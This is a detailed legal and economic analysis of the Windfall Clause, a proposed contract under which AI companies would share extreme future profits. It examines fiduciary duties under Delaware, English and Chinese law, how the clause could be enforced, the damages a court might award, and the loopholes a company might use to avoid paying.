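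The clause could also discourage the signatory from investing after the windfall arrives. A project that returns 15% before tax returns 11.9% after a 21% tax, enough for shareholders who want 10%. If the company is also in the clause's 20% bracket and gets no tax relief on the payment, the return falls to 8.9%, and the company would drop the project. O’Keefe and colleagues reply that a company this rich will still invest enormous sums, and that by then sharing the gains may matter more than adding to them. Both points may be true, but the company would still drop some worthwhile projects.

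Larks notes a related flaw in the definition of profits. The clause counts profits before tax, so if a government responded to a windfall with very high taxes, the tax and the clause payment together could exceed 100% of any extra profit. A tax of 60% and a payment of 50% would cost the company $1.10 for each extra dollar it earned. Counting profits after tax would solve the problem, but it would also let a national tax reduce what the rest of the world received.

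Bova and colleagues borrow a rule for their model under which no company is bound until every competitor has signed. Signing would then put no company at a disadvantage to its existing competitors. But any one company could block the clause by refusing to sign, and the rule would not protect signatories from competitors founded later.

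## Whether company directors may lawfully promise away future profits

The directors who commit a company to a contract manage money that belongs to other people. Doubts about whether they may lawfully promise part of it to the world delayed work on the Windfall Clause for years. The legal question depends mostly on the law of Delaware, where more large American corporations are incorporated than in any other state.

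### What directors owe, and how courts check

Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company and its shareholders. To be loyal, they must not use the company for their own ends, and to be careful, they must inform themselves before they decide. A shareholder who thought a Windfall Clause gave investors' money to strangers would sue the directors for breaching this duty.

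Shareholder suits challenging a promise of future profits are hard to win because of the business judgment rule. The Delaware Supreme Court explained in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (Holland, 1991) that courts presume directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision served the company. The shareholder must rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a personal stake or were grossly careless. A shareholder can also allege waste, meaning a deal so one-sided that no sensible businessperson would accept it.

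O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons for this deference. Directors who feared lawsuits would avoid risky projects even when those projects offered shareholders the best expected return. Judges who know how a gamble turned out also tend to think it more foolish than it was. Both reasons apply to a promise whose cost depends on an unlikely event.

The rule also gives directors more freedom the further ahead they plan. A board must maximize long-term value for shareholders, but Open Casebook's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*, a commentary for law students, points out that the board decides how long the long term is. Directors can defend a gift that costs money this year as an investment in goodwill that will pay off in twenty years.

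### What the gift cases allow

Section 122(9) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* lets every company make donations "for the public welfare or for charitable, scientific or educational purposes". The words "public welfare" could matter for a universal share, because a trust that paid everyone alike, including the rich, might not count as a charity. The section doesn't limit the size of donations, but Delaware courts require them to be reasonable and use the tax code as a guide. A US company can deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income in a year. It may lawfully give more, but it can't deduct the excess that year.

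The test of reasonableness comes from a 1969 case about a family company, Alexander Dawson, Inc. Girard Henderson, who controlled the company, asked its board to give stock worth $528,000 to a foundation for a boys' camp, and his ex-wife's holding company sued. Quimbee's case summary, *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*, puts the company's 1967 income at $19.1 million, so the gift was about 2.8% of that year's income. The court upheld the gift even though, according to Lexplug's *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson*, Henderson also controlled the foundation.

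A much larger gift came before the courts twenty years later. In 1989 a committee of directors at Occidental Petroleum agreed that the company would pay for a museum to house the art collection of its chief executive, Armand Hammer. Construction would cost about $50 million, and an annuity to fund the museum's operation would cost another $35.6 million. Together these came to 15% of the previous year's pre-tax earnings. Several shareholders sued, and some settled in return for modest concessions, such as Occidental's name on the building and a limit on later gifts to Hammer's charities.

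In *Sullivan v. Hammer* (1990) the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, approved the settlement. One side valued the gift at 7% of net income and the other at 15% to 17%. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the court called the gift reasonable without deciding which figure was right.

*Kahn v. Sullivan* is the best precedent for a large gift, but it is a weak one because neither court finally ruled that the gift was lawful. The Chancery judge considered only whether the shareholders who sued would probably lose at trial, and the Supreme Court considered only whether the judge had abused his discretion. The Chancery judge also called the settlement meagre and said he might have voted against the museum if he had been on the committee.

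The case is more useful as a lesson in procedure. Eight outside directors considered the gift using a 96-page legal memorandum, and hired independent lawyers after the judge criticised them for not having any. The judge found the directors independent, although the objectors pointed to Hammer's close ties to at least four of them. A board considering a Windfall Clause should take similar care and commission a written estimate of the cost. It should also exclude any director who draws a salary from the distributor, because O'Keefe and colleagues think the business judgment rule would probably not protect that director's vote.

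They found no modern case in which an American court struck down a company's gift. But they found only a handful of challenges, and none involved a gift remotely as large as a windfall payment.

### Dodge and eBay

Critics of the clause would rely on two cases in which the people running a company openly said they were not trying to maximise shareholders' returns. In the first, Henry Ford stopped paying special dividends in 1916, although the Ford Motor Company had a huge surplus. He said the company had made too much money and he wanted to share the benefits with workers and customers by expanding production and cutting prices. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court held that a business exists primarily for its shareholders' profit and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. It allowed spending on employees'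 welfare that was incidental to the business, but not a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense. But the court let Ford's expansion go ahead, because judges are not business experts.

In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled a "poison pill", a device that makes it ruinously expensive to buy a large block of a company's shares. Craig Newmark and Jim Buckmaster, who controlled the website Craigslist, had adopted it to protect the site's public-spirited culture from a future owner. Craigslist offered most of its classified advertisements free, and eBay owned 28.4% of the company. The judge held that people who choose to operate as a for-profit company and take investors' money cannot defend a policy that openly refuses to maximise the company's value for its shareholders.

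Neither case was about a charitable gift, and neither company claimed that its generosity would pay for itself. Directors who sign a Windfall Clause could make that claim, and they should record their reasons at the time. But this may be awkward, because much of the benefit comes from employees and the public believing that the company sincerely wants to share. If the company advertises its selflessness, a shareholder can use those statements as evidence when comparing its directors with Henry Ford.

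### The defence from expected cost

A company that made $5 trillion in 2060 and gave away $488.12 billion would be making by far the largest corporate gift in history. But O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the directors' decision by its expected cost when they signed, decades earlier, when a windfall was unlikely. To estimate that cost, the court should multiply the payment by the chance that the company will ever owe it, then discount the result for the years between signing and payment. If the directors could rationally believe that the benefits of signing exceeded this cost, the business judgment rule should protect them.

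Delaware case law offers some support for this. In a 2007 case about Tyson Foods, shareholders objected to a consultant's contract that would keep paying benefits to his wife after his death. The Court of Chancery remarked that a claim that the payments were waste would depend on the cost of the risk when the company made the contract, not on what it eventually paid.

O'Keefe and colleagues also compare the clause to stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Facebook was valued at $100 million in 2005. Later that year it gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy shares at six cents each. He used them in 2012 and 2013 to buy 120 million shares and made more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options were worth little when the board granted them, so it would be a mistake to say that the board had paid him fifty times the company's value.

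The comparison with stock options shows that a company may make a promise that could become extremely expensive, but not that it may make such a promise to a charity. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, part of an unfinished series on the clause in different legal systems, rejects the analogy because options give managers a reason to increase the company's value, while a windfall payment gives nobody that incentive. The Delaware Code also lists stock options under a separate power, so the test of reasonable gifts doesn't apply to them. Still, both promises become expensive only when shareholders have also done very well, which makes the clause easier to defend than a fixed debt.

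### What happens as a windfall gets closer

The defence works best with the example from the 2020 report, a 1% chance of owing $488.12 billion every year from 2060, 41 years after the calculation. O’Keefe and colleagues reduce each payment by a tenth for every year of waiting, which gives

$$0.01\times\sum_{t=41}^{\infty} 488.12\times 0.9^{t}\approx 0.649 \text{ billion dollars.}$$

The usual way to discount at 10% is to divide by 1.1 for each year, not to multiply by 0.9, and it gives $1.08 billion. That difference is small compared with the effect of changing the date or the probability:

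| First payment | Chance of a windfall | Cost today |
|---|---|---|
| 41 years away | 1% | $0.65 billion |
| 41 years away | 10% | $6.5 billion |
| 4 years away | 1% | $32 billion |
| 4 years away | 10% | $320 billion |

Much of the original defence depends on the long wait before the first payment. Moving that payment from 41 years away to four makes the promise almost fifty times as expensive, while raising the chance of a windfall from 1% to 10% makes it only ten times as expensive. A company that might earn a windfall within a few years cannot tell a court that the promise costs about as much as an ordinary charity programme. O'Keefe and colleagues partly accept this, writing that signing would not be a breach of duty "unless windfall profits were imminent".

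A leading company would also have trouble claiming that its chance was small. If it has raised money by telling investors that it expects to transform the world economy, a shareholder who sues will quote those statements.

The directors could reply that the cost should be compared with the profits the company expects. A 10% chance of earning $5 trillion a year, starting in four years, is worth about $3.28 trillion by the same formula. The company would give up $320 billion of that, or 9.8%. With a 1% chance and a start in 2060, it would give up much less money but the same 9.8% share, because the date and the probability affect the profits and the payments equally.

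This reply is a good answer to the objection that the gift is unreasonably large. The judge in the Occidental case assessed the $85 million gift relative to the company's net worth and income. Measured this way, the example falls just within the 10% guide. But the payment formula's rates rise, so the payment exceeds 10% of profits once a company earns about 1.91% of GWP, and exceeds Occidental's 15% at about 3.8%. No court has decided whether the guide can apply to profits that a company only hopes to earn. Applied literally, it would allow no gift from a laboratory that is losing money, because the laboratory has no profits.

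The comparison with profits doesn't show that the company gets enough in return. Cheaper recruitment would save far less than $320 billion, so the directors would have to point to protection from expropriation. If they believed there was a 30% chance that a government would seize the entire windfall, giving away 9.8% of it would need to reduce that chance to about 22% to pay for itself. Directors could reasonably believe that it would, and the business judgment rule would not require them to prove it. But they would need to have considered the question seriously, and they could not rely on the promise being cheap.

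### How long shareholders have to object

O'Keefe and colleagues find that shareholders would normally have three years from the signing of a Windfall Clause to sue over it. Directors of the shipping company Seaboard approved a ten-year charter in 1986, and a shareholder sued in 1990, arguing that each payment was a new wrong. The court disagreed because any wrong had happened when the company made the contract. A company that signed a Windfall Clause long before any windfall could therefore be safe from such a suit by the time it owed anything. However, the three-year limit is a guideline that judges may depart from in unusual circumstances, and a company that renegotiated the clause after its prospects improved would be making a new decision that shareholders could challenge.

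Even a successful suit might not cancel the promise. Delaware judges are reluctant to take away the contract rights of an innocent third party, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect them to see the distributor as one. In a 2012 case about the energy company El Paso, the judge thought the directors had probably breached their duties but refused to rewrite the merger agreement, because the buyer had never agreed to the new terms. Courts have been less protective of a party that took part in the wrongdoing, and they might see a distributor that way if it hurried a company into signing when both knew a windfall was close.

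### Public benefit corporations

Delaware also allows a company to become a public benefit corporation. Its directors must then balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company, and the public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation (its founding document). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's operating company became one in October 2025. Both companies' stated purposes refer to AI benefiting humanity.

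This form makes a Windfall Clause much easier to defend. Directors of an ordinary company must argue that sharing profits will eventually help shareholders, but directors of these companies can also argue that sharing serves the stated purpose. The objection in *eBay v. Newmark* is much weaker here, because investors bought shares in a company that had announced an aim besides profit. Under the Delaware statute, a balancing decision satisfies the directors' duties if they are informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it.

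Shareholders can challenge how the directors strike the balance only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Members of the public cannot sue, even if the company's stated purpose is to benefit them.

The form permits sharing but doesn't require it. A board could decide that building safe AI was benefit enough and pay all the profit to shareholders. But it could not ignore shareholders altogether, so a promise to give away the entire windfall would be harder to defend than a promise to give away a fifth. There is very little case law on how a board should balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit. Since 2020, a simple majority of the voting shares has generally been enough to turn such a company back into an ordinary one, unless its own rules require more. The change would not cancel a contract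 the company had already signed, but it would make a new one harder to justify.

### Changes in company law and tax

In 2024 Delaware added section 122(18) to the Delaware Code, after a court struck down an agreement that gave a company's founder a veto over many of its board's decisions. A company may now make binding agreements with current or prospective shareholders about what it will and won't do, in return for at least the minimum consideration its board sets. This could help a distributor that is going to receive shares. For example, the company could promise not to sell its AI business without the distributor's consent. Directors must still follow their fiduciary duties when they use this power. The section does not cover a distributor that would receive cash but never hold stock.

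Further amendments in 2025 made it harder to challenge deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a personal interest, if disinterested directors approve them. That could help a founder who wanted the company to give to a favourite foundation. The amendments did not change the test for whether a gift is reasonable.

Tax law has become slightly less favourable. For tax years beginning after 2025, a US company can deduct only the part of its charitable gifts that exceeds 1% of its taxable income, and the deduction is still capped at 10% of that income. Suppose a company makes no other gifts and its taxable income equals its profits. Under the illustrative formula, if it earned 1% of GWP, it would pay 0.9% of its profits and could deduct none of this. If it earned 2% of GWP, it would pay 10.45% and could deduct 9% that year. At a tax rate of 21%, the 1% threshold adds little to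 the cost of a large windfall payment, but it removes the tax benefit from the small early payments meant to get companies used to giving.

Another tax rule is more awkward for a worldwide share, because a company that gives to a charitable trust or fund can deduct the gift only if the recipient uses the money in the United States. A distributor could avoid this restriction by organising itself as an American charitable corporation instead.

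### Giving shares away now

A company could also give the public some of its shares immediately. If a company worth $500 billion, with taxable income of $10 billion, gave away 5% of its shares, the gift would cost existing shareholders $25 billion. That is two and a half times its annual income and 25 times the $1 billion implied by the 10% guide. If the company instead promised the 5% only in the event of a windfall, and the possibility of a windfall accounted for a fifth of its value, the promise would cost shareholders $5 billion.

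Directors making the immediate gift could not defend it by pointing to a low expected cost, because the gift does not depend on an unlikely event and the shares already have a market price. The gifts in the Theodora and Occidental cases were 2.8% and about 15% of a year's income, so neither is much of a precedent for a gift of 250%. But the gift is only 5% of expected profits, about half the share of the windfall that the Windfall Clause takes in the $5 trillion example. A court would therefore find the gift modest or extraordinary depending on whether it compared the gift with the company's value or with this year's income.

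Directors would be much safer if they first got approval from a fully informed majority of shareholders with no personal interest in the gift, although under Delaware law only unanimous approval can excuse outright waste. Founders can avoid the problem by giving away their own shares, since they don't need to show that this benefits the company. A new company can write the public's share into its certificate of incorporation before it raises money, so that every investor knows about it.

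Directors who sell control of a Delaware company must also seek the best price for shareholders, which they cannot do if they give control away. This is one reason O'Keefe and colleagues prefer non-voting shares, though a minority stake would also avoid the problem.

### England and China

English directors have more freedom. They must act in the way they honestly believe will promote the company's success, and the Companies Act requires them to consider the long-term consequences of their decisions. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a court would intervene only if they acted in bad faith or made a decision that no reasonable director could have thought good for the company. There seems to be no limit on the size of a donation. Giving shares is harder, because under the default rules a simple majority of shareholders must approve the new issue, and 75% must agree to waive the right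 to buy the shares first. This would not be an obstacle for Google DeepMind, because its parent company, Alphabet, can supply all the votes.

O'Keefe and colleagues stress that they are not experts on Chinese law. They found that the 2013 company law required companies to "bear social responsibilities", though no court could enforce this. A revised law, in force since July 2024, adds that the state encourages companies to take part in public welfare activities. Chinese companies can deduct donations of up to 12% of their profits and carry any excess forward to later years. These rules suggest that moderate giving is welcome, but they don't settle whether directors could promise away a fifth of a future windfall.

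The parent companies of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, so Chinese law may not govern their directors' decision to promise away future profits. Under Cayman law, directors must act in what they honestly consider the company's best interests. O'Keefe and colleagues think this standard is similar to Delaware's, and perhaps easier for directors to meet.

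## Whether a court could make a company pay

Suppose a company signs a Windfall Clause, later earns $2.53 trillion in one year, and refuses to pay the $264 billion it owes under the illustrative formula. The distributor sues. Even if the company's directors acted lawfully when they signed, a judge must still decide whether the clause is a binding contract and, if so, what to do about the breach.

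### Whether there is a contract

American and English courts don't normally enforce a bare promise to make a gift. They require consideration, meaning that each side gives or promises something to the other, but they rarely ask whether the exchange is fair. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, by John Bridge, then a law student, cites a 1959 case in which English judges accepted three used chocolate wrappers as consideration. A distributor could therefore provide consideration by paying the company a dollar, or by promising to set up aid programmes and publicise the company's part in them. O'Keefe and colleagues think promises like these would make the clause an ordinary contract.

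A distributor that gave nothing in return for the promise could invoke promissory estoppel. Under this doctrine, an American court may enforce a promise if the company should have expected others to act on it, they did act on it, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, gives the example of a son who gives up his home to live on land his mother has promised him. But the court may limit the remedy "as justice requires". If the distributor had spent $50 million preparing for the windfall, a cautious judge might award it $50 million rather than $264 billion.

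The *Restatement* exempts charities from having to prove that anyone acted on a pledge. California and New York still require some action, though O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up the distributor would be enough. The exemption won't help a trust that pays everyone alike if courts don't count it as a charity, so drafters who want universal payments should make sure the distributor gives something in return.

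In England, promissory estoppel can be used only as a defence, so no one can sue on it. A deed, a document signed with certain formalities, binds the company even without consideration (something given in return for the promise). But English courts won't order specific performance for someone who gave nothing, so Bridge recommends using a deed and also having the distributor give consideration.

Competition law could also undo the contract. Bova and colleagues modelled a clause that would bind nobody until every competitor had signed. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that the British competition authority might treat a promise that rivals will also sign as an agreement to restrict competition, which would make the clause void. The authority could also fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. If our company has a profit margin of 20%, the largest possible fine is about $1.26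 trillion, less than five years of payments under the clause, so the company might well prefer the fine. Bridge thinks such a ruling is unlikely but advises signatories not to campaign for others to join, or even to advertise that they have signed. A company that signed partly to win public goodwill would find that advice hard to follow.

### Who could sue

The distributor can sue because it is a party to the contract. Members of the public usually can't sue over a contract between other people unless the parties meant to give them enforceable rights. Drafters could give everyone that right, but few people would use it, because each person's equal share would be $33, less than the cost of a lawyer. O'Keefe considers a huge number of individual claimants the worst arrangement for enforcing the clause, although class actions might help them coordinate.

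A single distributor has a much larger stake, but its managers may be timid or too friendly with the company. If it is a charity, usually only a state attorney general can sue the managers for misusing its money. O'Keefe and colleagues note that attorneys general have little incentive to do so, and they suggest borrowing the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne's idea of a "contract plaintiff", an outside organisation that the charity's charter entitles to monitor and sue the managers. The charter could also let this organisation sue if the managers fail to pursue the company or quietly forgive its debt.

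O'Keefe and colleagues also sketch a Windfall Trust, with every living person as an equal beneficiary. Beneficiaries of a trust can hold its trustees to account, so a person in any country might ask a court to make the trustees sue the company. This would give the public some power over enforcement without requiring each person to bring a separate claim.

### What the distributor would win

Once the company has earned the profits, the distributor can calculate and claim the amount owed. Bridge, who is generally pessimistic about the clause, sees no reason for a court to be sceptical of a claim for overdue payments. But the company could still gain from delay. Suppose it withholds $264 billion and earns 20% a year on the money, while the case takes five years and the court adds interest at 8% a year. The company will then have $657 billion and owe $388 billion. The contract should therefore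 set a high interest rate or require the company to pay disputed sums into a neutral account during the case.

A company that breaks its promise before the windfall arrives is much harder to deal with. For example, it might sell its most promising AI division to a company that hasn't signed. The distributor has then lost only a chance of being paid, and the court must decide what that chance was worth.

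A reader commented on Bridge's *New Sequence—Towards a worldwide, watertight Windfall Clause*, the first post in the series, that a company could escape its promise for little money if a court valued the promise as of the day of signing. In O'Keefe and colleagues' 2019 example, the company could pay $650 million to escape an obligation that had seemed only 1% likely at signing but later came to $488 billion a year. Bridge was at first fairly optimistic, because English courts compensate for losses that both sides had in mind when they signed, and a Windfall Clause is entirely about enormous future profits. English courts also normally value a loss at the date of the breach.

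After studying the cases, Bridge concluded that damages would probably be far too small. An English judge awards nothing for a lost chance that was only "remote speculation", and a claim that one company is about to earn over 1% of GWP may sound like speculation until it happens. The distributor would have to prove the claim with technical evidence that the company holds and may hide. Suppose the clause would pay $1 trillion if the division succeeded, and the company privately puts the chance of success at 30%. By that estimate, the distributor's expected loss is $300 billion. A judge who put the chance at 2% would award $20 billion, and one who considered it speculation would award nothing.

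This problem is worse because the directors' best defence against their own shareholders is that a windfall was very unlikely when they signed. If they put that in writing, the company can later use the same document to argue that the distributor's loss was speculative. The distributor would then have to persuade the judge that a windfall had become much more likely since.

Specific performance, a court order that the company do what it promised, would avoid the need to value the chance. But courts usually order it only when money is inadequate compensation, and a judge may think money is adequate for a broken promise to pay money. English courts also won't make a company break a contract with an honest third party, so once the company has sold its AI to an honest buyer, the distributor may be able to claim only damages.

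Bridge argues that breaking the promise would usually be the company's cheapest option, which economists call efficient breach. Let *W* be what the company expects to pay if it keeps its word, *q* the chance that the distributor wins in court, *D* the damages it would then receive, and *L* the company's other costs, including lawyers and lost reputation. The company gains from a breach if

$$qD + L < W.$$

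In the example, *W* is $300 billion. If the distributor has an even chance of winning $20 billion and the company's other costs are $5 billion, the breach costs the company $15 billion on average. Even a 90% chance of having to pay the full $300 billion wouldn't deter it completely, because it would save $30 billion on average, before its other costs. Economists sometimes defend efficient breach because the party that breaks the contract can fully compensate the other side and still be better off. Here the company would gain mainly because it did not fully compensate the public.

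Bridge acknowledges that the calculation leaves out reputation and the possibility that managers sincerely want to share. Bridge also urged the clause's supporters to consult an experienced barrister before relying on it. The analysis covers only English law, but courts in other countries with English-based legal systems calculate damages in broadly similar ways, so changing the governing law may not solve the problem.

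### Repairs to the contract

Bridge suggests letting a panel of experts decide what the lost chance was worth. Courts rarely overturn such decisions, and AI experts may be less likely than judges to dismiss a windfall as science fiction. But the company would ask for sceptics on the panel. It would also know more about its own technology than any of the experts, so it could break the contract whenever it thought their estimate too low.

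Alternatively, the contract could state that both sides consider a windfall a realistic possibility, which might stop the company from later calling it speculation. Bridge thinks an English court would probably strike out this statement as a penalty, because it could make the company liable for billions over profits it might never have made. Directors who signed it would also weaken their own defence against shareholders.

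The parties could avoid estimates by fixing the damages in advance, as liquidated damages. English courts enforce a fixed sum unless it is out of all proportion to the injured party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept, and American courts also refuse to enforce penalties. If a contract set damages of $300 billion for selling a division worth $5 billion at the time, the sum would look like a penalty. A court would be more likely to accept $1 billion, but a company expecting a windfall would willingly pay that to escape its promise.

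Fixing a method for calculating the payment would be better than fixing a sum. For example, a company that sold its AI could owe each year the amount that would have been due under the payment formula on the buyer's profits from that AI. If the AI failed, the company would owe nothing, so a court would have less reason to call the term a penalty. Nobody would need to estimate the chance of a windfall. But the distributor would need to see the buyer's accounts, and the seller might not have enough money left to pay.

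*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on agreements between AI agents, suggests that where records can establish a failure, the contract could provide a remedy that has a checkable trigger and is paid from funds reserved beforehand. The paper leaves the design to future work. A Windfall Clause could use the same idea by having the company deposit shares or convertible bonds with an independent trustee when it signs. The trustee would hand them to the distributor once audited profits passed the threshold, and the company would have to go to court to stop the transfer. Cash wouldn't work as well because the company can't set aside profits it hasn't made yet.

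Another advantage of shares is that English courts often treat those in private companies as unique, so they are more willing to order a company to hand them over than to award only damages. Anyone can buy shares in a listed company, so Bridge says its clause should promise a special class of shares that the distributor couldn't get elsewhere. O'Keefe goes further and describes turning the promise into a financial security as the "gold standard". This seems the most useful of the repairs because it leaves a judge with the least to estimate.

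### Moving profits and paying dividends

A company may try to avoid paying without openly breaking the contract, most simply by booking its profits in another company under the same ownership. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would have the parent company sign the contract and would count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they were earned. Standard accounts already combine the profits of a parent and the subsidiaries it controls.

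This doesn't deal with a separate company owned by the same shareholders. *England & Wales & Windfalls* describes how a signatory could move its AI patents and software rights to such a company and then rent them back at an extremely high price. If our signatory paid $2.41 trillion in rent, its profit would fall from $2.53 trillion to about $120 billion, and it would owe nothing. The same shareholders would collect the rent. A contract can't bind a company that never signed it, but it can base the signatory's bill on both companies' profits. The signatory would then owe $264 billion but have only $120 billion in profits, and the distributor would have to recover the rest from the other company. American courts can reverse transfers that a debtor makes to keep property from its creditors, a power that O'Keefe and colleagues mention as a safeguard.

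They also rely on the duty of good faith, which American law includes in every contract. The duty matters because no drafter can list every trick in advance. English judges are much more reluctant to recognise such a duty. Bridge found that the Court of Appeal had considered a written good-faith clause only once in the previous decade and had interpreted it narrowly.

New York may be moving in the other direction. Business Law Today's *Is New York ‘Reimagining’ the Implied Covenant of Good Faith* quotes Judge Garcia's dissent in a case about a multi-million-dollar construction loan, decided by the state's highest court. Garcia objected that the majority had made it much easier to use the duty of good faith to rewrite contracts between well-advised businesses. If that is right, a distributor would prefer New York law to English law, but a company's lawyers would know this when they negotiated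 which law to use.

Paying dividends early is a less promising way for a company to avoid paying what it owes. Dividends don't reduce its profit, so they don't reduce the amount owed, but the company could send all its cash to shareholders and have nothing left for the distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a company may pay dividends only from its surplus, after allowing for its debts, including what it owes under a binding clause. The company could still get the money to shareholders in other ways, such as buying assets from them at absurd prices. A court would probably recognise this as bad faith, because shareholders are unlikely to own anything besides their shares worth over a hundred billion dollars.

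### Selling the AI

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company wouldn't gain by selling its AI to a company that hasn't signed, because the sale price would count as profit. In their example, two-thirds of the value goes to the distributor and one-third to shareholders, so if the AI were worth $9 trillion in future profits, the distributor would get $6 trillion and shareholders $3 trillion.

| What the company does | Distributor receives | Shareholders receive |
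|---|---|---|
| Keeps the AI | $6 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Sells it for $6 trillion | $4 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Sells it for $9 trillion | $6 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Sells it for $12 trillion | $8 trillion | $4 trillion |

Shareholders gain only if the buyer pays more than $9 trillion, and then the distributor gains too. Bridge thinks such a sale is quite possible, since a government might care more about distant profits than the company does and offer a very high price. That wouldn't be bad for the public. The argument therefore works if the buyer pays the full value to the company and everyone knows that value.

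Bridge and the reader who commented on *New Sequence* found ways to violate each of these conditions. The reader imagined a large shareholder who believes that a division has a 30% chance of producing a windfall, which hardly anyone else has noticed. If a windfall would make the division's AI worth $9 trillion, the AI is worth $2.7 trillion in expectation. But if buyers put the chance at 1%, the division will sell for only $90 billion. At the rate in the example, the distributor would receive $60 billion from the sale instead of an expected $1.8 trillion. If the clause had the same lower threshold as the illustrative formula, the distributor would receive nothing.

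The seller's shareholders can still keep much of the profit. Suppose the buyer pays in its own shares, which entitle them to half of whatever the division earns. They can then expect $1.35 trillion, compared with $0.9 trillion if their company had kept the division. The buyer's original owners can expect the other $1.35 trillion, so both groups gain at the public's expense.

O'Keefe and colleagues say that selling the AI for too little would breach the directors' duties. But those duties protect shareholders, who benefit from this sale and so have no reason to complain. If anything, the duties give directors a reason to approve it.

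The buyer could also pay the shareholders directly. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, Bridge imagines a buyer that each year pays the signatory a little less than the amount that would trigger the clause and sends the rest to the signatory's shareholders. Suppose the AI earns 2% of GWP, or $2.53 trillion a year, and the buyer pays the signatory 0.99% of GWP and its shareholders another 0.9%. Under the illustrative formula, the distributor would get $11 billion a year instead of $264 billion. The shareholders would be $114 billion a year better off than if their company had kept the AI and honoured the clause, and the buyer would keep $139 billion a year.

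Drafters can close this route by counting anything the buyer pays to shareholders as the signatory's profit. A more general solution is to forbid the company from selling its AI unless the buyer also signs the clause. Bridge would add a duty to tell the distributor at least a day before certain transfers of AI rights, so that it could ask a court to stop them. This notice could be vital, because a company can transfer software rights instantly and an English court will usually let an honest buyer keep them.

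O'Keefe suggested to Bridge that the distributor could own part of the AI itself as soon as the company developed it. The distributor's rights might then continue after a sale, as a lender's claim on a house does. But the distributor would have to show which AI system the contract covered, and companies replace their systems constantly. A claim on all the company's AI would avoid that difficulty, though it would make other lenders and investors nervous.

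### Issuing shares outside the clause

The company's existing shareholders might also reduce the value of the distributor's shares by misusing the preferred shares that O'Keefe and colleagues would let a signatory sell to new investors.

Suppose the distributor owns 10% of the ordinary shares, and the company expects to pay $2.5 trillion a year in dividends. The distributor would receive $250 billion. The company then sells its other shareholders, at a very low price, preferred shares that entitle them to the first $2 trillion. Only $500 billion is left for the ordinary shares, and the distributor gets $50 billion.

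O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the directors would still owe fiduciary duties to the distributor as a shareholder. The distributor could therefore challenge the sale as unfair, which gives it much better protection than it would have if the company only owed it money. But such a suit takes years, and the directors would say the company needed the money. So the contract should limit how many exempt shares the company can issue and require it to sell them to outside investors at a fair price.

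### Leike's trillion-dollar search for loopholes

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the company could spend far more on finding loopholes than the drafters could spend on preventing them. Leike wrote that a company that made $11 trillion in a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. The drafters must finish their work long before then, while the windfall is still uncertain and nobody will give them a large budget. Even if they had $10 million, the company could spend a million times as much.

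Leike's figures fit a clause that takes everything above $1 trillion, as in Bostrom's original example. Under the illustrative formula, with the world economy at its 2026 size, a company that made $11 trillion would owe about $1.96 trillion. It could rationally spend up to that amount to avoid one year's payment, which is still far more than anyone has spent on a lawsuit.

Leike looked for cases with similarly unequal budgets and found none. When American states sued the tobacco industry, the companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years, but the states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two British campaigners over a leaflet. The campaigners spent about £30,000 in ten years while the company reportedly spent several million dollars, a ratio of less than a thousand to one. The campaigners lost, and the European Court of Human Rights later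 ruled that they had not had a fair trial. Leike argued that if courts struggle with that imbalance, there is no evidence that they could cope with one a thousand times greater.

One answer is that extra legal spending eventually stops helping. Once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars is unlikely to change the judge's mind. O'Keefe agreed and added that the outcome depends heavily on who the opponent is. A single recipient with a claim of $1.96 trillion also has an enormous incentive to fight. If it had an even chance of winning, its claim would be worth almost $1 trillion, and investors would lend it enough to hire excellent lawyers. O'Keefe would also make the company pay the distributor's legal fees.

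The clause's small early payments could also remove most of the imbalance at trial. A company earning 0.5% of GWP in 2026 would owe about $5 billion, and the distributor could save some of it for a future lawsuit.

The imbalance in drafting is harder to remove. Once the contract is signed, the company's lawyers can spend years studying it, while the drafters cannot change it without the company's consent. Even a distributor with a trillion dollars may lose in court if the contract has a loophole. Drafters can reduce this risk inexpensively by paying several law firms to search the contract for loopholes before anyone signs it. They could also give the distributor power to close new loopholes later, but few companies would agree to that unless an independent body had to approve the changes.

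### A company stronger than the courts

A company with windfall profits could ignore a court's ruling even if its contract had no loopholes, but O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to make defiance harder.

The first way to make the guarantee enforceable is to choose courts with wide reach whose judgments people obey, preferably where the company keeps valuable property. An AI company can move its software abroad quickly, but it can't easily move its data centres. A court in a country that hosts many of them could order officials to seize the equipment or stop it from operating. Without any data centres in its country, a court could do little except ask other countries for help. Even in a host country, the government might be unwilling to enforce the order if it depended on the company's AI for its economy or defence.

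If the distributor owned shares in the company, it could receive money as an owner instead of collecting a donation each year. To back out, the company would have to take away shares the distributor already held, which might make other investors worry about their own. But a shareholder depends on the law as much as a creditor does. The directors could keep the profits in the company instead of paying dividends, and the non-voting shares that O'Keefe and colleagues recommend would give the distributor no power to replace them. Voting shares would be more useful, but only if the distributor had enough of them and managers still obeyed shareholders.

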